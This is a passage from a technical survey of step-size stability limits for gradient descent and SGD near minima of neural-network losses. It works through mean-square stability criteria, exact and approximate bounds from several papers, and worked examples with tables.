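For linear networks, the growth of the eigenvalues also means that the sharpness has a positive smallest value on the set of minima. There is therefore a critical step size above which every minimum is unstable, and GD then converges to a minimum only from a set of starting points with zero volume. In example (a) the critical step size is 1. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar call a minimum weakly stable if the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most 2/η. This criterion can overestimate the critical step size, because stability requires the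 largest eigenvalue to be below 2/η. By their definition, the minima of example (b) would be weakly stable up to η = 2, three times the true limit.

They also trained nonlinear networks on images of handwritten zeros and ones, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 32 units and several depths. With a smooth activation and the squared loss, GD converged from a smaller proportion of random starts as the step size grew, and no run converged above η = 1. This suggests that these networks also have a critical step size, although the proof covers only linear networks.

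### Cross-entropy loss

Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which is zero on an example only if the network gives the correct class probability exactly 1. No finite parameters achieve this, because the softmax function turns the network's outputs into probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. As Chemnitz and Engel point out, M is then empty, and their theorem does not apply.

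With cross-entropy, a model with one weight w and one example has loss log(1 + exp(−w)), which keeps decreasing as w grows. Its second derivative is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This is 0.25 at w = 0 and tends to zero as w tends to infinity. With η = 20, the bound 2/η is 0.1, and the curvature is below it for all w above 2.06. Whatever the step size, GD eventually reaches a region flat enough for it to be stable. Gan cites work on logistic regression with separable data that reached the same conclusion for more parameters: the minimiser is at infinity, the sharpness vanishes there, and the unstable phase is temporary. So in this setting, the condition that sharpness be below 2/η does not distinguish between possible end points. Wu and colleagues restricted their experiments to the squared error because the quadratic approximation fails for cross-entropy.

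The difficulty comes more from the targets 0 and 1 than from the form of the loss. If a binary classifier is trained on soft targets, such as 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, each example's loss has its minimum at a finite output. At parameters where the predictions match every soft target pᵢ, each per-example gradient is zero and the Hessian is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)gᵢgᵢᵀ. The analysis of GD then applies with gᵢ replaced by √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) gᵢ. For targets of 0.9 and 0.1, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.09 for every example, so the largest stable step size is about 11 times the one for the squared loss with the same kernel matrix.

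## Mean-square stability of SGD and its exact step-size limit

Under GD the same matrix, I − ηH, multiplies the displacement at every step. Under SGD the matrix depends on the batch. Let Hᵢ = gᵢgᵢᵀ be the Hessian of the loss on example i at an interpolating minimum, so that H is the average of the Hᵢ. The linearised step is then

δₜ₊₁ = Aₜδₜ, where Aₜ = I − (η/B) Σ Hᵢ, with the sum over the batch.

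The batches are independent, so the Aₜ are independent random matrices with a common distribution, and a run is a product of them. Some runs may converge while others diverge, so stability can reasonably be defined in more than one way. This section defines it by averaging over all runs.

### The mean and the mean square

The batch at step t is independent of δₜ, so the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

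E[δₜ₊₁] = (I − ηH)E[δₜ].

The average displacement follows GD exactly at any batch size. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that it therefore stays bounded if and only if η ≤ 2N/λmax. We can infer little about individual runs from this result, because displacements in opposite directions cancel in the average.

Squared distances cannot cancel. Wu and colleagues call a minimum linearly stable if there is a constant K such that

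E‖δₜ‖² ≤ K‖δ₀‖² for every t and every starting displacement.

This condition is called mean-square stability, and like the GD condition it restricts only the normal part of δₜ. The squared length of the average displacement is at most the average squared length, so every mean-square stable minimum satisfies the GD condition, but not every minimum that satisfies the GD condition is mean-square stable.

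### The escape example

Wu and colleagues trained a network with GD on FashionMNIST images, some with corrupted labels, until it was close to an exact solution. They then switched to SGD with the same step size. The run left the solution quickly and converged to a different one, which did better on new images. To explain this they built an example with a single parameter x and two "examples" with losses

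f₁(x) = min{x², 0.1(x − 1)²} and f₂(x) = min{x², 1.9(x − 1)²}.

The total loss is their average. Both losses are zero at x = 0 and at x = 1, so both points are exact solutions. Near x = 0, each loss is x², with second derivative 2. Near x = 1, the second derivatives are 0.2 and 3.8, which also average 2. (The text of the 2018 paper gives 0.1 and 1.9, which are the coefficients, and a GD limit of 2. The second derivatives are twice the coefficients, so the GD limit is 1.)

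GD has the same stability limit at both minima. For single-example SGD near x = 1, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − 0.2η or 1 − 3.8η with equal probability. The average of the squares of these factors is

(1 − 2η)² + 3.24η²,

where 3.24 is the variance of the two curvatures. This is at most 1 when η ≤ 4/7.24 ≈ 0.5525.

| Minimum | Curvatures | GD limit | Mean-square limit, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
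| x = 0 | 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 0.2 and 3.8 | 1 | 0.5525 |

Wu and colleagues used η = 0.7, which lies between the two limits at x = 1. The two factors are then 0.86 and −1.66, with mean −0.4 and mean square about 1.75. After 20 steps of the linearised algorithm, the expected displacement has shrunk by a factor of about 10⁸, while the expected squared displacement has grown by a factor of about 70,000.

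In the simulations, SGD started near x = 1 always escaped and converged to x = 0, and SGD started near x = 0 never left. GD converged to whichever minimum it started near. The typical SGD run moves away from x = 1 because one step on each example multiplies the distance by 0.86 × 1.66 ≈ 1.43, so the growth in the average distance is not due only to a few extreme runs. From a distance of 10⁻⁵, where the plotted run starts, the escape takes about 60 steps.

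### Non-uniformity

For a network with many parameters, the expected squared distance after one step from a given δ is δᵀE[Aₜ²]δ. With batches drawn without repetition,

E[Aₜ²] = (I − ηH)² + pη²Γ, where Γ = (1/N) Σᵢ Hᵢ² − H² and p = (N − B)/(B(N − 1)).

The number p measures the strength of the sampling noise. It is 1 for batches of one example, 0 for the full batch, and close to 1/B when B is much smaller than N. If E[Aₜ²] has no eigenvalue above 1, no step increases the expected squared distance, whatever the direction of δ. Wu and colleagues gave this sufficient condition for stability, which is also necessary when there is only one parameter.

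They define the non-uniformity s as the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Γ. It is zero if all examples have the same Hessian, and in the escape example it is 0 at x = 0 and 1.8 at x = 1. Bounding the two terms of E[Aₜ²] separately gives a simpler pair of conditions:

sharpness ≤ 2/η and s ≤ 1/(η√p).

For small batches, the bound on non-uniformity is roughly √B/η. The allowed minima lie in a rectangle when sharpness is plotted on one axis and non-uniformity on the other. A larger step size shrinks both sides of the rectangle, while a smaller batch shrinks only the non-uniformity side.

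The rectangle includes some unstable minima. With one parameter, sharpness a and non-uniformity s, the full stability condition is a² + ps² ≤ 2a/η. This describes half an ellipse that fits inside the rectangle and touches its upper side only at a = 1/η. Flatter minima must therefore have a non-uniformity well below the rectangle's upper limit.

Measurements on small image sets agree with these predictions. With η = 0.01 on the CIFAR10 images, GD ended at solutions with non-uniformity of about 350, while SGD with batches of 4 ended at about 100, below the bound of 200. Across many runs with different initialisations, every solution lay inside the predicted rectangle. Batches of 25 gave non-uniformity close to the bound, while batches of 4 gave non-uniformity well below it and lower sharpness.

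Wu and colleagues also tested the bound by starting SGD from solutions found by GD. They used two GD solutions found with η = 0.1, one on FashionMNIST and one on a version with extra randomly labelled images. Both had sharpness just under 20, and their non-uniformity was 45.2 and 51.7 respectively. At the same step size, the bound on non-uniformity for SGD is 10 with single examples and 20 with batches of 4, and SGD left both solutions at both batch sizes. With batches of 100 the bound is 100, and SGD stayed at the second solution.

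These tests do not prove that the bound is a true limit, because the simple pair of conditions is necessary for the sufficient condition but not for stability itself. The experiments also found that sharpness and non-uniformity were roughly proportional across the trained networks, including a 14-layer residual network trained on 10,000 images. This proportionality does not follow from the theory, but it would explain why smaller batches led to flatter minima as well as more uniform ones.

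For single-example SGD on a scalar-output network, the sufficient condition takes a simple form. Let κᵢ = ‖gᵢ‖², which is the diagonal entry Gᵢᵢ of the kernel matrix. Since Hᵢ² = κᵢHᵢ,

E[Aₜ²] = I − (η/N) Σᵢ (2 − ηκᵢ)gᵢgᵢᵀ.

If the gradients are linearly independent, this matrix has no eigenvalue above 1 exactly when η ≤ 2/κᵢ for every i, which means the step size can be at most 2 divided by the largest diagonal entry of G.

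The exact mean-square limit can be higher than the sufficient condition gives. For the kernel matrix [[4, 1.6], [1.6, 1]], the sufficient condition gives 0.5, the exact limit is about 0.560, and the GD limit is about 0.852. When η is between 0.5 and 0.560, the next step increases the expected squared distance for some displacements. But the steps also turn the displacement away from these directions often enough that the expected squared distance shrinks in the long run.

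### A closed recursion for the second moment

An exact criterion must therefore keep track of direction. The number E‖δₜ‖² does not determine E‖δₜ₊₁‖², but the matrix

Vₜ = E[δₜδₜᵀ]

does determine Vₜ₊₁, and its trace is E‖δₜ‖². This is the approach of Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*. Since Aₜ is independent of δₜ,

Vₜ₊₁ = E[AₜVₜAₜ],

where Vₜ on the right is a fixed matrix and the expectation is over the batch only. One can evaluate the expectation by counting. Example i is in the batch with probability B/N, and two given examples are both in it with probability B(B − 1)/(N(N − 1)). The result is

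Vₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH)Vₜ(I − ηH) + pη²[(1/N) Σᵢ HᵢVₜHᵢ − HVₜH].

The first term is what GD would produce, and the second comes from the sampling noise. The right-hand side is linear in Vₜ.

Ma and Ying derive such a recursion for the moments of every order k. For k = 1, their criterion reduces to the GD condition. For k = 2, a minimum is stable if and only if the map from Vₜ to Vₜ₊₁ never increases the Frobenius norm of a positive semidefinite matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and a positive semidefinite matrix is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

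Restricting to positive semidefinite matrices is natural because they are exactly the possible second-moment matrices of a random starting point. The map is also symmetric, so if it increases the norm of some matrix once, that matrix has a component along an eigenvector of the map whose eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value. Applying the map repeatedly makes that component grow without bound.

This condition determines when a minimum is mean-square stable, but it is hard to check because it requires a search over matrices with as many rows and columns as the network has parameters. For the FashionMNIST network with 898,510 parameters, such a matrix has about 8 × 10¹¹ entries. Ma and Ying also gave a simpler condition, that every eigenvalue of the map lies between −1 and 1. They proved only that it is sufficient for stability, because an eigenvector whose eigenvalue lies outside this range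 might not be positive semidefinite, and then it would not describe any distribution of displacements.

### The exact limit

Mulayoff and Michaeli closed this gap and turned the criterion into a formula for the step size. The formula uses two linear maps on matrices U of the same size as H:

C: U ↦ ½(HU + UH)

D: U ↦ (1 − p)HUH + (p/N) Σᵢ HᵢUHᵢ.

(Here D is this map, not the number of parameters.) If we stack the columns of U into one long vector, C and D become ordinary matrices:

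C = ½(H ⊗ I + I ⊗ H)

D = (1 − p)H ⊗ H + (p/N) Σᵢ Hᵢ ⊗ Hᵢ,

where ⊗ is the Kronecker product. Both are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues. Expanding the recursion for Vₜ gives

Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ − 2ηCVₜ + η²DVₜ.

Let ⟨U, W⟩ be the sum of the products of corresponding entries of U and W. The map I − 2ηC + η²D has no eigenvalue above 1 exactly when η⟨U, DU⟩ ≤ 2⟨U, CU⟩ for every U. The largest step size that satisfies all these inequalities is twice the minimum of ⟨U, CU⟩/⟨U, DU⟩ over all U with ⟨U, DU⟩ > 0. In matrix form it is

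η* = 2/λmax(C†D),

where C† is the pseudoinverse, which inverts C where possible and is zero on the matrices that C maps to zero.

By the theorem, the expected squared normal distance stays bounded if and only if η ≤ η*, and it tends to zero if η < η*. The stable step sizes therefore form a single interval starting at 0. The limit η* = 2/λmax(C†D) has the same form as GD's limit of 2 divided by the sharpness, and Mulayoff and Michaeli call λmax(C†D) the generalised sharpness.

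For the full batch, p = 0 and C and D have the same eigenvectors. Each pair of positive Hessian eigenvalues λ and λ′ gives an eigenvalue of C†D equal to their harmonic mean, 2λλ′/(λ + λ′). This mean is largest when λ and λ′ both equal the top eigenvalue, so the formula reduces to the GD limit.

The proof needs the top eigenvector of the map to be positive semidefinite, or at least that one can choose it so. The map is a sum of terms of the form U ↦ YUY with Y symmetric. If U is an eigenvector, so is Uᵀ, with the same eigenvalue, and we can therefore take every eigenvector to be either symmetric or skew-symmetric (Uᵀ = −U). Mulayoff and Michaeli show that for any skew-symmetric U there is a symmetric matrix of the same norm for which the quadratic form is at least as large in absolute value. For a symmetric U with eigenvalues uₖ and orthonormal eigenvectors vₖ, each term contributes

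⟨U, YUY⟩ = Σₖ Σₗ (vₖᵀYvₗ)² uₖuₗ.

Because the squared factors are never negative, replacing every uₖ by |uₖ| cannot reduce the absolute value of the sum, and it leaves the norm of U unchanged. The new matrix is positive semidefinite, so a positive semidefinite matrix attains the largest eigenvalue, and no eigenvalue is larger in absolute value. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, by which a matrix with nonnegative entries has a top eigenvector with nonnegative entries, rests on the same idea. The simpler condition of Ma and Ying is therefore exact.

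The limit η* depends on the network only through the kernel matrix. In an orthonormal basis of the normal space, the gradients gᵢ can be taken as the columns of the symmetric square root of G, and H becomes G/N. The search over U then runs over N by N matrices. For single-example SGD it is the minimisation of

2 Σᵢ ‖Ugᵢ‖² / Σᵢ (gᵢᵀUgᵢ)².

For a thousand training examples, C and D restricted to the normal space still have a million rows each, so computing η* directly is practical only for small N. However, any particular U gives an upper bound on η*, and so a necessary condition for stability. Mulayoff and Michaeli take U = vvᵀ for a unit vector v. The bound is then the one-parameter formula along v,

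η* ≤ 2a/(a² + pσ²),

where a and σ² are the mean and variance over the examples of the curvature vᵀHᵢv. Taking U to be the identity instead leads to tests based on traces and Frobenius norms.

### Equal gradient norms

If B = 1 and all gradients have the same squared norm κ, the exact limit follows without the general theorem. A step on example i changes the squared distance by

‖δₜ₊₁‖² − ‖δₜ‖² = −η(2 − ηκ)(gᵢ · δₜ)².

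Averaging over the examples replaces (gᵢ · δₜ)² by δₜᵀHδₜ, which is at least λmin/N times the squared normal distance. The tangent part is the same on both sides and drops out. When η < 2/κ, the expected squared normal distance therefore shrinks at each step at least by the factor 1 − η(2 − ηκ)λmin/N. When η > 2/κ, it grows at least by the factor 1 + η(ηκ − 2)λmin/N. The mean-square limit is exactly

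η* = 2/κ.

At η = 2/κ, each step reflects δ in the hyperplane orthogonal to gᵢ, so the distance stays the same. The first formula holds for every sequence of examples, so in this case the limit applies to each run as well as to the average. Above the limit, no step of any run reduces the distance.

In example (b), κ = 4, so the limit for single-example SGD is 1/2, against 2/3 for GD. At η = 0.6, GD reduces the error a thousandfold in 31 steps, while under SGD the expected squared distance grows by between 24% and 72% at each step. The example also shows how much the simpler tests can miss:

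| Test for example (b), B = 1 | Largest η allowed |
|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.667 |
| Sharpness and non-uniformity, separately | 0.577 |
| One-parameter formula, best direction v | 0.569 |
| Exact limit | 0.5 |

Along the top eigenvector of H, both examples have curvature 3, so the variance is zero and the one-parameter formula gives only the GD limit. Even the best single direction does not give the exact limit, because the matrix U that gives it is the identity on the normal space and so weights both normal directions equally. The full sufficient condition of Wu and colleagues, before it is split into two conditions, does give 0.5.

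### The effect of the batch size

The batch size enters only through p. We can write D as the map for the full batch plus pE, where E is the map

E: U ↦ (1/N) Σᵢ (Hᵢ − H)U(Hᵢ − H),

which measures how much the Hessians of single examples differ from their average. For positive semidefinite U, ⟨U, EU⟩ is never negative. As p grows, each ratio ⟨U, CU⟩/⟨U, DU⟩ can therefore only fall or stay the same, and so can the smallest of them. A larger batch has a smaller p, so η* never falls as B grows, and it reaches the GD limit at B = N. Mulayoff and Michaeli connect this with the common observation that small batches lead to flatter minima. Their result shows only that fewer minima are stable for small batches, and it does not determine which of the stable ones SGD will find.

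They also describe a mixture algorithm that has the same step-size limit as SGD with batches of size B. At each step it uses a single example with probability p and the full batch otherwise. Both algorithms produce the same sequence of second-moment matrices, although their individual runs look different. With N = 1,000 and B = 32, p is about 0.03, or roughly one single-example step in every 33.

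If the escape example instead has 1,000 training examples, half with curvature 0.2 and half with curvature 3.8 at the minimum x = 1, the one-parameter formula gives the exact limit η* = 4/(4 + 3.24p).

| B | p | Mean-square limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.249 | 0.832 |
| 32 | 0.030 | 0.976 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

For the general case, Mulayoff and Michaeli proved that η* is at least 1 − ε times the GD limit, for any ε between 0 and 1, whenever

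B ≥ ((1 − ε)/ε) · λmax(C†E)/λmax(H).

In the example above, the second fraction is 0.81, so a batch of 8 is enough to come within 10% of the GD limit. The exact formula gives 0.909 of that limit at B = 8 and 0.897 at B = 7.

Mulayoff and Michaeli conclude that SGD has nearly the same stability limit as GD even for moderate batches, because p is roughly 1/B. This holds only if λmax(C†E) is not much larger than the sharpness. If the N gradients are mutually orthogonal with equal squared norm κ, the sharpness is κ/N and the GD limit is 2N/κ, but the limit for batches of size B is 2B/κ. With 1,000 examples and batches of 32, the largest stable step for SGD is 3.2% of the largest for GD. The SGD limit is this low because single-example steps, though rare in the equivalent mixture, each have a curvature 1,000 times the sharpness.

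In terms of the kernel, λmax(C†E) is at most the largest diagonal entry of G, so a batch size B of at least (1 − ε)/ε times N·maxᵢGᵢᵢ/λmax is enough. If the diagonal entries are all equal, the factor N·maxᵢGᵢᵢ/λmax is the trace of G divided by its largest eigenvalue. This ratio is close to 1 when one eigenvalue dominates and equals N when all eigenvalues are the same, so moderate batches are enough for kernels with a dominant eigenvalue.

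### The MNIST experiments

Mulayoff and Michaeli tested the limit on ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with the squared loss on part of the MNIST handwritten digit images. They coded the ten classes as zeros and ones.

The experiments were designed to push SGD to its stability limit. All runs started from the same point, with weights so large that the nearest minimum was unstable. In each run, the step size started very small and gradually increased to its final value, which prevented divergence while SGD moved to flatter regions. A run counted as converged when its loss stayed below 10⁻⁶ for 200 consecutive epochs.

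For small batches, the final sharpness was far below 2/η. For B ≥ 32, the curves of sharpness against step size nearly matched 2/η, as for GD. The same pattern appeared when the batch size varied at three fixed step sizes, 0.043, 0.012 and 0.002, for which 2/η is about 47, 167 and 1,000.

Computing the generalised sharpness required too much computation, so they bounded it from below with the one-parameter formula, maximised numerically over the direction v. At a stable minimum the true value must lie between this bound and 2/η. For B = 1 and B = 2, the two curves coincided over a wide range of step sizes, so SGD had stopped at the edge of its mean-square stable region, well inside the region where GD would be stable. This is good evidence that the formula predicts the limit for a real nonlinear network, at least at these two batch sizes. It does not show that ordinary training ends at the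 limit, because the large initial weights and the slow increase of the step size were chosen to produce that outcome.

The close match for tiny batches also means that, in these networks, the worst second-moment matrix was concentrated on a single direction, unlike in example (b). For larger batches, the lower bound moved away from 2/η. Mulayoff and Michaeli take this to mean that more directions become involved, but note that their numerical maximisation may have stopped at local maxima for some settings. They also found that the curvature along the top eigenvector of H varied strongly between examples at large step sizes but hardly varied at small ones.

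### Minima that do not interpolate

Mulayoff and Michaeli extend the analysis to minima with nonzero training error, provided every per-example Hessian is positive semidefinite. Linear models always meet this condition, but neural networks may not because of the residual term in the Hessian.

The limit η* is the same as before, but below it the normal displacement no longer tends to zero. It fluctuates around the minimum with a steady average size. If there is one parameter, every example has curvature a and the per-example gradients are b or −b with equal frequency, the expected squared distance settles at

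ηpb²/(2a − ηa²).

For small η, the excess loss is proportional to the step size, so halving η roughly halves it. Mulayoff and Michaeli suggest that this explains the familiar drop in training loss when the step size is reduced.

If the per-example gradients have a component in the null space of H, the iterates perform a random walk in these flat directions, and their expected squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps.

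## Trace, Frobenius norm and noise kernel norm: simpler tests for SGD

The exact mean-square limit requires a search over N by N matrices, which is impractical for most training sets. Several groups have looked instead for a single number, computed from the kernel matrix G, to compare with the step size. The largest eigenvalue of G is not enough to determine whether SGD is stable.

If all N output gradients have squared norm κ, the limit for single-example SGD is 2/κ, as the previous section showed. The GD limit also depends on the angles between the gradients. It is 2N/κ if they are mutually orthogonal and 2/κ if they are identical. With 1,000 examples and κ = 4, the GD limit is 500 for orthogonal gradients and 0.5 for identical ones, while the SGD limit is 0.5 in both cases. GD averages the per-example gradients, which shrinks the step along each one by a factor of N if they are orthogonal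 but not if they are identical, whereas single-example SGD does no averaging.

The number κ is the mean diagonal entry of G, which equals the trace of G/N and so the sum of the eigenvalues of G/N. In both cases, then, the GD limit is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of G/N, and the SGD limit is 2 divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

### The trace bound

When the gradients have different lengths, the trace still gives a necessary condition. Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that every linearly stable minimum of single-example SGD satisfies

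tr(H) ≤ 2/η.

Their definition requires that the second-moment matrix Vₜ = E[δₜδₜᵀ] never exceed V₀ in Frobenius norm, which is equivalent to mean-square stability. One test matrix is enough to derive the bound. Let V₀ be the identity on the normal space, so that ⟨V₀, V₀⟩ = N, and let κᵢ = Gᵢᵢ. After one step

⟨V₀, V₁⟩ = N − 2η tr(H) + (η²/N) Σᵢ κᵢ².

At a stable minimum this cannot exceed N, so

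(η/N) Σᵢ κᵢ² ≤ 2 tr(H).

The mean of the κᵢ² is at least the square of their mean, which is tr(H)², and dividing by tr(H) gives the bound.

The inequality before the last step is stronger and allows step sizes only up to 2Σκᵢ/Σκᵢ². For the kernel [[4, 1.6], [1.6, 1]] this gives 0.588, while the trace bound gives 0.8 and the exact limit is 0.560. Together, the trace bound and the sufficient condition of Wu, Ma and E place the exact limit between 2 divided by the largest diagonal entry of G and 2 divided by the mean diagonal entry. For larger batches the same argument gives tr(H) ≤ 2/(pη), which is about 2B/η when B is much smaller than N.

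Ma and Ying earlier proved tr(H) ≤ 2D/η, where D is the number of parameters. For an overparametrised network, this is weaker than the bound implied by the GD condition. H has only N positive eigenvalues, each at most 2/η, so its trace is at most 2N/η. With 1,000 examples, a million parameters and η = 0.1, Ma and Ying's bound is 20 million, the GD bound is 20,000 and Wu and Su's bound is 20.

Wu and Su tested the bound on a two-layer ReLU network with 100 hidden units, trained on 300 examples in 100 dimensions. They started from large weights and clipped large gradients, because SGD with large steps often diverged early in training. In the run they plot, clipping stopped by itself after about 4,000 steps, and the trace kept falling until it was below 2/η. Across step sizes, the final trace stayed close to 2/η. Wu and Su note that stability explains the upper limit but not why the trace fell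 throughout training.

### Loss stability and noise alignment

Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, call a minimum stable if the expected loss under linearised SGD never exceeds a constant times its starting value. Wu and Su later named this loss stability. When λmin > 0, it is equivalent to mean-square stability for the linearised algorithm, because the loss lies between λmin/(2N) and λmax/(2N) times the squared normal distance. But it leads to a different bound, and the argument for that bound also applies where SGD has not converged.

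The expected loss after one SGD step is the loss after a GD step plus a noise term,

(η²/2B) tr(HΣ),

where Σ is the covariance of the single-example gradients. The GD part is never negative, so one can drop it. Wu, Wang and Su then define an alignment factor, written ρ here,

ρ = tr(HΣ)/(2L‖H‖²),

where ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm. If ρ is at least ρ₀ everywhere, each step multiplies the expected loss by at least η²ρ₀‖H‖²/B. A stable minimum must therefore satisfy

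‖H‖ ≤ √(B/ρ₀)/η.

In kernel terms, ‖H‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G, divided by N.

The bound is useful only if ρ does not become small. Near an exact fit, Σ is roughly the average of rᵢ²gᵢgᵢᵀ. If the squared residuals are unrelated to the gradients, this average is 2L·H, and ρ = 1. More precisely, let χᵢ = gᵢᵀHgᵢ, the sum of the squares of row i of G, divided by N. If we neglect the full-batch gradient, ρ is the average of the χᵢ weighted by the per-example losses, divided by their plain average, so it is at least the smallest χᵢ divided by the mean χᵢ.

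Neglecting the full-batch gradient is not always safe. In example (b), with errors along (1, 1), the full-batch gradient lowers ρ from 1 to 0.1, and the bound allows step sizes up to 1, above the GD limit of 2/3. A second version keeps the GD part and uses the larger value of ρ. For B = 1 it is ‖H‖ ≤ 2/(ρη), which limits the step size to 0.632 in example (b).

For linear networks with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, Wu, Wang and Su proved that ρ is at least 1. In a convolutional network, ρ fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 while the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold. They also ran GD almost to convergence and then switched to SGD at the same step size, as Wu, Ma and E had done. The loss grew exponentially and was high within about ten steps. For two VGG networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 data, the Frobenius norm at the end of training was close to the bound, and the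 bound became tighter as the batch size fell.

In Wu and Su's smaller experiments, the Frobenius norm hardly changed as the networks grew, but the trace increased considerably, which does not support the trace as a universal test. They suggest that large networks often move about in a region of low loss without converging, so they need only loss stability, while small networks converge and must also satisfy the trace bound.

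Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, later tested in more detail the premise that noise follows curvature. Within single fully connected layers, they compared the noise variance along each of the top 1,000 eigenvectors of the Hessian with the curvature in that direction. The variance closely followed a power of the curvature (R² above 0.99). The exponent was close to 1 for the squared loss, as the premise requires, but reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy, so there the noise was more concentrated in the sharpest directions than the premise assumes.

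Zhang and colleagues explain the difference through the per-example Hessians, each of which has one dominant eigenvalue. Under cross-entropy, examples with a larger dominant eigenvalue have eigenvectors that align better with the top directions of the full Hessian. Under the squared loss, eigenvalue size and alignment are almost independent. When they replaced every dominant eigenvalue with the mean, the result hardly changed for the squared loss, but the exponent fell towards 1 for cross-entropy.

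This supports the alignment argument for the squared loss, but the fits test whether noise variance is proportional to curvature within a layer and do not measure ρ. The exponents also vary between layers, and the layers together do not follow a single power law.

### Coherence

Dexter, Ocejo and colleagues (2024), in *A Precise Characterization of SGD Stability Using Loss Surface Geometry*, measure how much the per-example Hessians overlap. Their coherence σ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries √tr(HᵢHⱼ), divided by the largest eigenvalue of any single Hᵢ. For the squared loss at an interpolating minimum, √tr(HᵢHⱼ) = |gᵢ · gⱼ|, so

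σ = λmax(|G|)/maxᵢ Gᵢᵢ,

where |G| is the kernel matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The coherence is 1 for orthogonal gradients and N for identical ones. (The paper gives √N for identical gradients, but the largest eigenvalue of an N by N matrix of ones is N.)

Dexter and colleagues prove that linearised SGD diverges if the sharpness is above 2/η or above

(σ/η)(N/B − 1)^(−1/2).

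Here divergence means the expected norm of the product of the step matrices tends to infinity, which implies mean-square instability. The theorem holds for any loss that is a sum over examples, so it also covers cross-entropy with smoothed labels.

If G has no negative entries, λmax cancels from the second condition, which becomes

η > N/(maxᵢ Gᵢᵢ · √(N/B − 1)).

For orthogonal gradients of squared norm κ, the exact step-size limit is 2B/κ. The test matches it at B = N/2, but with 1,000 examples and B = 1 it detects instability only above 31.6/κ, almost 16 times the true limit. Dexter and colleagues infer from their condition that the batch size must grow with the square of the step size to preserve stability. In the orthogonal case it need only grow in proportion to the step size, so the quadratic rule is an artifact of the test.

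The theorem also assumes that each example enters the batch independently with probability B/N. The batch size therefore varies, which adds noise and changes the stability limit. For the kernel [[4, 1.6], [1.6, 1]] with B = 1, SGD diverges at learning rates above 0.5 according to the test. The mean-square stability limit is about 0.488 under this sampling rule, but 0.560 with exactly one example per step. The test therefore does not apply directly to batches of fixed size.

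*A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) applies the same measure to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser designed to find flat minima. Both algorithms favour solutions with high coherence, and SAM diverges more strongly from those with low coherence.

### The noise kernel norm

Agarwala and Pennington (2024), in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, follow the residuals instead of the parameters. Let Rₜ = E[rₜrₜᵀ], an N by N matrix whose trace is 2N times the expected loss. Averaging one linearised step over the random batch gives

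Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ − (η/N)(GRₜ + RₜG) + (1 − p)(η²/N²)GRₜG + p(η²/N) G diag(Rₜ) G,

where p is the noise strength from the previous section, (N − B)/(B(N − 1)), and diag(Rₜ) keeps the diagonal of Rₜ and sets the other entries to zero. The last term exists only because of sampling. It feeds the squared residual on each example back into the error on all the others. This recursion has the same exact stability limit as Mulayoff and Michaeli's, because the linear map from normal displacements to residuals is invertible when λmin > 0.

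The recursion acts on N² numbers. To reduce them to N, Agarwala and Pennington write the residuals in terms of the eigenvectors vₖ of G and ignore correlations between different eigenvectors. Let ℓₖ = λₖ/N be the eigenvalues of G/N and let qₖ be the expected squared component of the residual along vₖ. Then one step replaces qₖ by

aₖqₖ + pNη²ℓₖ² Σₘ Cₖₘqₘ,

with

aₖ = (1 − ηℓₖ)² − pη²ℓₖ² and Cₖₘ = Σᵢ vₖ(i)²vₘ(i)².

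In the main text of the paper, the formula for the matrix A, which has the aₖ on its diagonal, is missing the factor η² in the last term. The appendix includes it, and the recursion requires it. In example (b) with B = 1 and η = 0.1, the correct values of aₖ are 0.4 and 0.8, while the formula without η² gives −8.51 and −0.19.

The noise kernel norm K is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries

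pNη²ℓₖCₖₘℓₘ/(1 − aₖ).

The denominator is the fraction of the squared error in mode k that a step would remove without noise, and the numerator measures the error that the noise adds. With the full batch, K = 0. The threshold of instability is K = 1, where the noise adds as much error as the step removes.

Agarwala and Pennington's theorem also requires A to have norm below 1. This is too strict for very small batches, because aₖ can then be below −1 even though SGD is stable. For instance, one of the aₖ is −1.4 in example (b) with B = 1 and η = 0.4. Instead of the norm condition, the theorem only needs every aₖ to be below 1.

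If the eigenvectors spread evenly over the examples, so that every Cₖₘ is 1/N, the norm is a simple sum:

K = p Σₖ ηℓₖ/(2 − (1 − p)ηℓₖ).

Example (b) satisfies this exactly, because its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. With B = 1, the norm K is η(3 + 1)/2 = 2η, which reaches 1 at the exact limit, η = 1/2. Whenever B = 1 and the eigenvectors are evenly spread, K is η tr(H)/2, so K < 1 is the trace condition.

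When N is large and each batch contains many examples, p is small and the sum becomes the high-dimensional approximation

K ≈ (η/B) Σₖ ℓₖ/(2 − ηℓₖ).

Eigenvalues close to 2/η have more weight here than in the trace. If the B largest eigenvalues of G/N all equal 1/η, K is at least 1, although the sharpness is half the GD limit. If every ηℓₖ is much smaller than 2, the approximation simplifies to (η/2B) tr(H). (The appendix omits the ½ in one place.) The high-dimensional formula does not work for two examples and B = 1. In example (b) at η = 1/2, it gives 3.33 instead of 1.

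The table compares the largest step size that each test allows for single-example SGD.

| Test, B = 1 | Example (b) | [[4, 1.6], [1.6, 1]] | 1,000 orthogonal gradients, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.667 | 0.852 | 2,000 |
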